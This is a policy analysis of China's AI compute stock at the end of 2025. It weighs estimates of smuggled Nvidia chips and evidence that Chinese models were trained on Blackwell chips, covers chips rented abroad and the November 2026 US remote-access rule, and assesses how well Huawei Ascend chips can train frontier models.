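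Nobody has measured the detection rate d for chips. Epoch AI based its median of about 25% partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 80% in its text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. Using 60% as the upper bound would raise the low end of the hand calculation from 191,000 to 255,000.

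A single detection rate also treats large and small schemes alike. If investigators find most billion-dollar schemes and miss most small ones, multiplying the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases by four adds several large schemes that don't exist. If large cloud companies hide diversion better than small brokers do, the same method undercounts large schemes.

New prosecutions also create a risk of double counting. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. They allege that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork, as *5G CATS* (2026) reports. At $25,000 per H100e, that is at most 12,000 H100e, and probably less because some of the servers held gaming cards. Adding the 12,000 to Epoch AI's median would be wrong, because dividing by 25% already assumes three undetected chips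 for every detected one, and those undetected chips include any that Earthmade shipped before 2026.

### Smuggled chips, counted as they are sold

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can talk to them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One dealer said some customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

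Epoch AI's resale method multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it used ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which gives 117,000 chips. Epoch AI guesses that dealers handle 82% of the trade and that buyers import the rest through their own shell companies. Dividing 117,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000 chips.

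The result depends heavily on the few largest dealers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China while the H20 was banned, between April and July 2025, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million of them. Epoch AI raised its upper limit for sales per dealer in those months to include a business of that size. Few reporters counted dealers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200.

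This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the random draws from both methods, with more weight on the diversion cases, to get a combined estimate of 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that interval, smugglers would have brought in more compute than China made and legally imported combined.

The lower bound of the combined interval is less reliable than it appears. It is higher than either method's own lower bound because a very low draw from one method is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. Narrowing the range this way is justified when the two methods' errors are independent, but here they are only partly independent. Three of the brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro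 case. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its diversion method alone gives a 5% chance that the total is below 180,000.

### Why the estimates agree

Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

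The three estimates share some inputs. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a similar simulation. Epoch AI's resale method uses CNAS's figures for the number of dealers and sales per dealer. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Both later estimates also include the Supermicro case, and ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when that news broke.

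The estimates differ mostly in the type of chip. Epoch AI counts 466,000 smuggled chips, 23% more than the roughly 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk together. In H100e the difference is 47%, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market, so a large Blackwell share is reasonable.

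ChinaTalk also counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as 1 H100e, but CNAS thought about a third of them were older A100s, each of which counts as only about a third of an H100e. With that mix, the 2024 figure falls to about 103,000 H100e and ChinaTalk's total to 415,000.

All of these estimates stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks recent prosecutions may have reduced smuggling since then, and legal H200s weakened the incentive to smuggle while buyers could get them. Nvidia's halt in November probably restores some of that incentive.

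### Customs records and university contracts

Trade statistics provide a check independent of indictments and dealers. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because smugglers have good reason to deceive Malaysian customs but little reason to deceive Chinese customs, since the goods are legal in China. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* dates the pattern to between April 2024 and June 2025.

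At $25,000 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 128,000 H100e. Blackwell servers give more compute for the money, and at the $17,700 per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, the same sum would buy about 180,000. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if the declared values included the larger mark-up, the count could be as low as 64,000. The gap may also have innocent causes, since countries often record goods in transit differently and some of the servers may hold no restricted chips.

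The customs gap is therefore evidence of smuggling through one country on the scale of the published cases. The missing servers may well include chips from those cases, so the 128,000 cannot be added to Epoch AI's total without risking double counting.

Counts based on procurement contracts are much smaller. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* searched contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, for about $1.7 million. The buyers often got the chips as small items in large mixed orders, from regional resellers without an established licence to sell Nvidia products. A state institute, for example, got four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

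Fifty-six chips are too few to estimate the national total, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate diversion. Some of the chips may not have been smuggled, since a contract signed in 2025 could be a resale of A100s or A800s imported before the bans. But the contracts show that buyers with no special connections could still get these chips through ordinary purchasing.

### Traces of Blackwell in published models

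On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of models that Chinese companies had released for public download. He concluded that six of them, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, had begun training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot export to China without a licence.

A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Software sets them to random values before training, which then adjusts them. The software generates these values from a single number, the seed, so the same seed and settings always produce the same sequence. Most developers use a program called PyTorch. On graphics chips, it generates random numbers with a method called Philox (*Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, 2026).

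The chip splits the job of generating random numbers among parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 units for Hopper chips, 148 for the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. Changing the number of workers changes where each random number ends up. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes an example of DePue's in which one worker out of 48 fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while one out of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

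Training normally overwrites a model's starting weights, but the weights for words and symbols that never appear in its training data can keep their original values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values, then tested each match on weights he had kept out of the search.

A search that large will produce some high-scoring matches by chance. If the scores of wrong combinations follow a normal distribution, the best of N should be about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, or 7.7 for six trillion combinations. DePue put the strongest accidental match at about 8. His best matches for the six models scored between 49 and 1,385, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them.

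DePue also ran the process on real chips. The Russian news story *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in DeepSeek-V3, an older model, and a Blackwell B300 could not. For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the B300 exactly matched 445 of 469 rows of weights and the H100 matched none. DePue found the same seed in both models, which would be a strange coincidence unless the company reused its settings.

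He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Getting 24 out of 24 right is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%, so the matches on physical chips are better evidence.

AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same layouts as Blackwell if its user switches off about half of its units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash, because AMD and Nvidia chips round some results differently. Of the 377 surviving values that the two chips would round differently, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models but has not excluded it. Use of the MI300X would make little difference to a count of restricted compute, since it also needs a licence for China (The Vanguard, *Study Links Six Chinese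 AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*).

The results have had limited independent checking so far. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news story, reports that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed them, but DePue has not named the researchers, and both companies compete with the developers in question. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November.

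Even if every match is right, the study adds little to the count of chips. It identifies the hardware that generated the starting values, but a developer could generate those on one machine and train on another. DePue estimates from the size of the models and their training data that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells. He assumes that developers used the same type of chip for both steps, and his range for V4-Flash alone is 250 to 4,500 chips. At 2.5 H100e each, 12,000 Blackwells are about 30,000 H100e, less than 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

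The method cannot distinguish a smuggled H100 from a legal H800, because all Hopper chips leave the same pattern, and Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers. It works only on published weights, and developers can probably avoid detection now by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor. DePue found no trace in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Model weights also don't show where the training chips were. A senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Nvidia had called an earlier report of smuggling by DeepSeek "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*). In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot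 had acquired servers with GB300 chips and also used GB300s in Thailand. Chips in Inner Mongolia count as foreign hardware held in China, while those in Thailand are compute used from abroad, which Tom's Hardware believed Chinese companies could still rent legally.

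## Chips abroad rented to Chinese developers, and the total pool

Chinese developers can train on Nvidia's best chips without importing any, by renting time on machines in other countries. ChinaTalk's median estimate of this rented compute is 1.03 million H100e, more than the combined compute of all the chips that Chinese companies had made by the end of 2025. Rented compute is the only large source of Chinese compute that the US government can still cut off, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to do that. The share that belongs in the unconditioned pool depends on how well the rule works.

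### How Chinese firms rent chips

In a typical arrangement, a data centre company in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers and leases some or all of them to a Chinese developer. The developer's engineers log in over the internet, upload their training data, run the job and copy the finished weights back to China, without the chips ever entering the country.

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces how renting chips abroad to Chinese developers became common. A US rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, had also advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its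 rules because the seller ships nothing to the user. In May 2025 the Trump administration shelved a Biden-era rule that would have limited such rentals.

Most of the renting happens in Southeast Asia. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, Malaysia is the main hub because it is friendly with Beijing, has a large Chinese-speaking population and welcomes data centres. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reports that chip shipments to Malaysia were already surging in July 2025, when companies including the American cloud provider Oracle were investing heavily there. Some companies that rent out chips also appear in smuggling investigations. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed rents out chips in Southeast Asian data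 centres to Chinese companies.

### ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute

ChinaTalk arrived at 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, by the kind of simulation it had used for smuggled chips, with a range of possible sizes for each known source. The inputs were:

- Clusters built abroad for Chinese companies. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia.
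- Facilities with a confirmed number of chips, such as those of INF Tech, which got much narrower ranges.
- Chips rented from American, European and other Asian data centres, with ranges that rely on tender documents and press reports.
- A multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered.

The multiplier is the weakest of these. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. It also heard many stories of Chinese customers approaching smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, but could not find out how many of those companies accept them. If the multiplier applies to the whole sum, a 20% error in it changes the estimate by about 200,000 H100e, nearly as much as all the H20s Nvidia sold to China.

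An October 2026 report by the think tank IFP, cited by Mint, puts remote access at 24% of China's AI compute, compared with the 36% implied by ChinaTalk's medians. If chips inside China come to 1.82 million H100e, a 24% share means about 570,000 H100e of rented compute, just under the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. The two reports may describe different dates, so the gap is only a rough measure of disagreement, but it suggests that ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million H100e may be too high. ChinaTalk's figure also counts capacity that Chinese firms can reach, some of which American customers could use.

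ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. That argument is weak because the heavy traffic during training runs between chips in the same data centre, and only commands, data and results have to cross the border. A reader commenting on the article made a similar point and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. Moonshot's alleged use of GB300s in Thailand is also a probable counterexample. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, cites a White House statement that the company trained its Kimi K3 model on those chips.

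### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting public comments. Two of its controls matter for rented compute.

The first depends on where the chips go. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies. In the other five countries, recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

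The second control depends on who uses the chips, and it applies worldwide. Sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States will supply "significant volumes" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate of all rented compute is about 1,350 times that threshold.

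The threshold covers all such customers of a data centre together. Sites that pool their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster among several buildings. A customer who splits a job among unrelated companies, a tactic Ansari warned about, may be harder to catch. Sellers must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use.

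Data centres that already supply significant volumes to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Operators that start later also need a licence, even if their chips arrived years ago. BIS will review applications case by case. Operators who miss the deadline face the threat of "future export restrictions", so the rule's main leverage is over their next chip delivery. Mint also lists fines, criminal charges and US trade blacklisting as possible penalties.

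The exemption for American companies removes only the licence for shipping chips to the five countries. WilmerHale notes that the control on remote users has no exception for data centres run by US companies. Oracle could therefore import chips into Johor without a shipping licence but would need a separate licence to supply ByteDance above the threshold. As the Johor cluster is the biggest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate, a large part of the rented compute may depend on a company that the US government can easily regulate.

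The rule also requires no licence for compute used only for recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance could rent chips to choose videos for TikTok users but couldn't legally use them to train a model that generates text. The same chips can do both jobs, so someone would have to check what they are running. According to the National Law Review, the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have never been exported.

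BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already covered renting wherever Chinese companies used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it tells operators who broke that rule to report themselves. That would make many dedicated clusters illegal from the start. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements contestable. They also seem to conflict with the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2026) May guidance that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop what they were doing.

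BIS's legal authority over cloud services is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to grant it that authority, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill but it has not become law, so a court might conclude that BIS lacks the authority. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department's lawyers reached that conclusion in the mid-2000s.

So far there is little evidence on enforcement. Mint reported in late November that Washington was sending more export control officers to its embassies to look for smuggling and would begin vetting the owners of Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. President Trump has talked about restricting data centres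 that US companies run abroad, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear what policy would follow. The political signals are mixed, as Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and Trump then helped him return. Mint still expects officials to enforce the rule because Congress is watching the case.

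### When rented chips belong in the pool

A rented chip is outside the unconditioned pool if the operator, or a government with power over the operator, knows who is using it and can cut off access before a training run finishes. Knowing the user is the harder part, because a Chinese developer that rents through a foreign shell company looks like any other customer. If H is the compute inside China, R is the rented compute and e is the share of R that enforcement really reaches, the pool is

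P = H + (1 − e) × R

With ChinaTalk's medians, H is 1.82 million H100e and R is 1.03 million:

- If e is 0, the pool is 2.85 million.
- If e is 50%, it is 2.33 million.
- If e is 80%, it is 2.02 million.
- If e is 100%, it is 1.82 million.

At the end of 2025, e was close to zero. Operators could have refused Chinese customers, but BIS was not asking them to, so 2.85 million H100e is the better estimate of what Chinese developers could then use unconditionally. For planning a safeguards scheme, 1.82 million H100e is the better starting point, because the scheme would need the same customer checks as the November rule. A government that couldn't carry out those checks couldn't enforce safeguards on American developers' foreign rivals either. Analysts should then add back the share of R they expect to evade the checks. Each ten percentage points of evasion adds about 100,000 H100e.

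This subtraction can be wrong for two reasons. Cutting off a rental doesn't recall a model the developer has already trained, so it doesn't undo the effects of compute used before the cut-off. Operators who lose their Chinese customers may also sell the chips to smugglers, and a chip smuggled into China moves from R to H, where no later enforcement can reach it.

### The stock at the end of 2025

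Adding the rented chips to the other three sources gives the total. The table also gives the total using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggled chips, and compares each line with a world stock of about 20 million H100e.

| Source | H100e, ChinaTalk's smuggling figure | Share of world stock | H100e, Epoch AI's smuggling figure | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 4.5% | 904,000 | 4.5% |
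| Legally imported chips | 463,000 | 2.3% | 463,000 | 2.3% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 2.3% | 660,000 | 3.3% |
| All chips in China | 1,819,000 | 9.1% | 2,027,000 | 10.1% |
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 5.1% | 1,026,000 | 5.1% |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 14.2% | 3,053,000 | 15.3% |

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate raises the stock inside China by 11% but its share of the world total by only one percentage point. The world total doesn't change because Nvidia's sales already include the smuggled chips. Across Epoch AI's full interval for smuggling (290,000 to 1.6 million H100e), the stock inside China is 1.66 to 2.97 million H100e, or 8% to 15% of the world total.

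ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, is probably too wide for a 90% range. It matches the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, which assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to square the distance from each median to its low or high end, add the squares and take the square root, which gives about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The errors aren't fully independent, but some of them offset each other, since a missing Megaspeed chip is either in China or still abroad. Adding medians also understates the total slightly, perhaps by 100,000 H100e, because the estimates for smuggled and rented chips could be too low by much more than they could be too high.

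Megaspeed also poses the clearest risk of double counting. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes some of the company's missing chips, so estimating its rental business from its chip imports would count those chips again as rented compute. It is also easy to mistakenly add chips from 2026, such as the licensed H200s, to a total that stops at the end of 2025.

None of the counts subtracts failed chips. If, for illustration, 5% of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the stock in China would shrink by only about 6%, or 110,000 H100e, because most of the chips there arrived in 2024 and 2025. Smuggled chips may fail permanently more often, since Nvidia won't repair them. Even at twice that rate, the correction would be about as large as the difference between the two smuggling estimates.

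### Two checks on the total

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, by Nick Corvino, also came to about 2.8 million H100e. The two ChinaTalk writers say they worked independently and compared results only at the end. The match makes a severalfold error less likely, but it doesn't show that either number is precise, and ChinaTalk claims only to be right within an order of magnitude. If both estimates are as uncertain as ChinaTalk's range for the chip count, they would fall within 5% of each other only about one time in ten, so the close agreement is partly luck.

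The demand estimate also can't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's smuggling figure implies 2.03 million H100e inside China, and if rented chips are 24% of the total, as IFP estimates, they add another 640,000, for a total of 2.67 million. That fits Corvino's result almost as well as ChinaTalk's own sum does, but chips inside China would be 76% of the total instead of 64%, which matters a good deal to anyone trying to enforce conditions.

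The second check is an official number. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article. One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. The quoted figure comes without a precision, and the result depends entirely on which one the analyst assumes:

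| Assumed precision | H100's speed, trillion operations per second | China's total in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit | 990 | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit | 67 | 24 million |

The 32-bit reading is impossible because it exceeds the world's entire stock. The 8-bit reading is unlikely, since Chinese-made and legally imported chips alone come to 1.37 million H100e. The remaining 16-bit reading puts the official total at 1.6 million, 12% below ChinaTalk's count of chips in China, which is the right comparison if officials counted only domestic data centres. The total falls between the counts with and without smuggled chips, so it doesn't show how many chips were smuggled in. It is also a weaker check on those counts than it looks, because the 16-bit reading was chosen to fit them.

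## How much of the pool can train a frontier model

At the end of 2025, China held chips equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, but no developer could have trained a model on all of them. Some of the chips are poorly suited to training, many are used to run models for users, and they are spread across hundreds of owners. An estimate of frontier training capacity therefore depends on how much computation one owner could devote to training one model.

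### From chips to training FLOP

The size of a training run is

training FLOP = N × p × u × t

where N is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is utilisation (the share of that peak the run achieves) and t is the training time in seconds.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has a 16-bit peak of about 790 trillion operations per second. Running for 90 days, 8,192 of these chips would perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 34% utilisation, or about 6 × 10²⁴ at 12%. One team that used the chip got 12% before tuning its software and 34% after. At 34%, 1,000 H100e yield about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

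The peak speed and the utilisation must refer to the same number format. The 34% utilisation is a share of the 910C's 16-bit peak speed. Multiplying it by the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second would double the answer.

Each discount belongs to one term of the formula. Weak memory, slow links and immature software lower u, and failures reduce t. Chips that are serving users or belong to other firms are excluded from N. An analyst who excludes chips with slow memory, then applies a low utilisation figure to the rest because of slow memory, has counted the same weakness twice.

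### Why chips run below their peak

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 910Cs. Utilisation was 11.67% with the open-source settings the team started from. It rose to 34.22% after the team changed how it divided the model among the chips, how the chips worked with their host processors, and the low-level routines for the slowest operations.

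Memory bandwidth limits a chip when numbers arrive from memory more slowly than the chip can multiply them. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an Ascend chip as having a matrix unit for large multiplications, a vector unit for simpler operations on long lists of numbers, and an engine that moves data. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, rates the Ascend 910C's matrix unit as strong and its vector unit and memory (HBM) bandwidth as relatively weak.

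The Shenzhen team's measurements agree. The matrix unit was busy more than 90% of the time during matrix multiplication. Sparse attention, in which a model consults only selected parts of a long text, took about a quarter of the computing time, and the vector unit was busy for only about 10% of that time because the chip was mostly fetching data.

Links between chips matter because no single chip can hold a model of this size, so the chips must exchange partial results many times in every training step. In the Shenzhen team's initial set-up, communication took 52% of the chips' working time. Some arrangements also leave chips waiting. If four groups of chips each hold a quarter of the model's layers and pass eight batches of data down the line, the last group is idle at the start and the first is idle at the end. China Telecom's engineers put the theoretical loss at 3/11, or 27%. They dropped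 this arrangement in a test on 1,024 chips and cut the time per step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds.

How much of this waiting engineers can remove depends on the software. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, years behind. In the Shenzhen case, software changes alone nearly tripled the speed of the same chips on the same model. China Telecom's engineers changed the model itself, replacing 60 layers with 45 wider ones to give the matrix unit more to do, which made training about 10% faster. A developer who moves from Nvidia has to spend engineers' time on such work. The Ascend 950 may make porting easier because it supports the way of running code that CUDA relies on.

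Delays also grow with the number of chips, since every chip in a step waits for the slowest. China Telecom found that its host processors sometimes started work late because other programs were competing for them. Fixing this raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. Utilisation measured on a small cluster therefore doesn't reliably predict utilisation on a large one.

Failures also take up a larger share of a run's time as the number of chips grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails once in five years and each failure sets the whole run back 15 minutes. A run on 8,192 chips would stop about every five hours and lose 5% of its time. A run on 50,000 chips would stop every 53 minutes and lose more than a quarter. Real failure figures for Ascend chips are scarce. China Telecom did not share failure rates for an earlier model, according to RCR Wireless' *China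 Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026).

### Huawei's 2026 chips sorted by use

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. The 950DT is intended for training and for writing answers. Writing answers takes much more memory traffic than prefill because the chip rereads the model's weights for each piece of text. The table uses Epoch AI's production estimates. The last column divides each chip's memory speed by its H100e value to show how well memory keeps up with arithmetic.

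| Chip | 2026 output, H100e | Memory speed, terabytes per second | Memory speed per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 379,000 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 910C | 344,000 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 950DT | 161,000 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | | 3.35 | 3.35 |

Excluding the 950PR leaves 505,000 H100e suited to training, or 57% of the year's output. This count is cautious, because the 950PR has almost as much memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as the H100 and could do some training. But China Telecom's engineers already treat memory as a limit on the 910C, and the 950PR has 20% less bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than that chip. Each 950PR used for prefill can also help training indirectly by freeing a 910C for other work.

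The larger doubt concerns the 950DT. If it slips into 2027, only the 344,000 H100e of 910Cs remain.

### Large linked systems and distant chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips in 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 in one rack. The CloudMatrix has enough switches for all its chips to send data at their full speed of 0.4 terabytes a second at once. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can each send 0.9 terabytes a second inside their rack but only about 0.1 outside it.

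The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. Huawei could not build a network that gives all of them full speed at once, so it arranged them in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight such groups. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a chip in another group has to pass through several switches over shared links, where it can meet congestion. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte a second per chip is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and it does not guarantee that speed between any two chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the speeds between distant parts of the system, which outsiders need to judge how well it would train a model.

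Good software can keep most traffic within a linked system. China Telecom kept frequent exchanges inside each system and sent only combined results between systems. Its 8,192 chips would fill more than 21 CloudMatrix systems, so the run depended on this separation. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), should suit large systems because the messages used to choose between the parts are small. The Shenzhen measurements support this, since that traffic took under 8% of the chips' working time, compared with 25% for combining results across copies and slices of the model.

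It is unclear how many of the new systems exist. Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said in September that Ascend 950 systems had entered large-scale commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Epoch AI lists the 8,192-chip version for the fourth quarter, so the systems already in use may be smaller. The Indian Express reported that Wang also said Huawei's largest linked clusters could support up to a million processors, but that figure describes the design, not a cluster any customer has installed.

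### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

In the best-known attempt, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

Huawei's researchers report training the company's Pangu models on its Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture of experts. Huawei sells the chips, so evidence from its customers is more useful.

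Customers' claims cover pre-training and post-training. Pre-training builds a model from random weights and, for most large models, takes most of the compute. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adjusts an existing model. Only pre-training shows that a developer could produce a frontier model without foreign chips.

| Model | Developer | Chips | Work on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image, January 2026 | Zhipu | Huawei servers, number not given | All training of an image generator |
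| TeleChat3, January 2026 | China Telecom | Ascend 910B, number not given | All training, 105 billion parameters |
| Meituan's model, June 2026 | Meituan | 50,000 domestic chips | Training, by the company's account |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, June 2026 | A Huawei-led team | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training only, 1.6 trillion parameters |
| Xing4.1-Preview, November 2026 | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pre-training, 285 billion parameters |

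The DeepSeek entry is the easiest to misread because it covers only post-training. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the 1,000-chip figure to the Shenzhen government. The project appears to be the one at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, where a team taught an existing model to solve scheduling and resource-allocation problems and raised its average test score from 70% to 77%. The work showed that 910Cs can hold and update a very large model, but the model had already been pre-trained elsewhere. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in serving models but were struggling with training.

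Xing4.1-Preview is the strongest documented case of pre-training. Its developers named the chip, gave the number of chips, and described what slowed them down. They published speed gains only relative to their own starting point, so the utilisation of the full run cannot be calculated from them.

The FLOP can still be estimated using a common rule that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. TeleChat3's largest model activates 4.7 billion parameters per token, and China Telecom says the series was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the largest model was trained on all of them, it took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Xing4.1-Preview activates 17 billion parameters, so the same number of tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 34% utilisation, 8,192 chips would finish that in eight days, and at 12% in about 23. The rule leaves out some of the computation for long texts, and China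 Telecom may have used more data, so the true figure could be several times higher. Even so, the run probably used only a fraction of what the cluster could deliver in 90 days.

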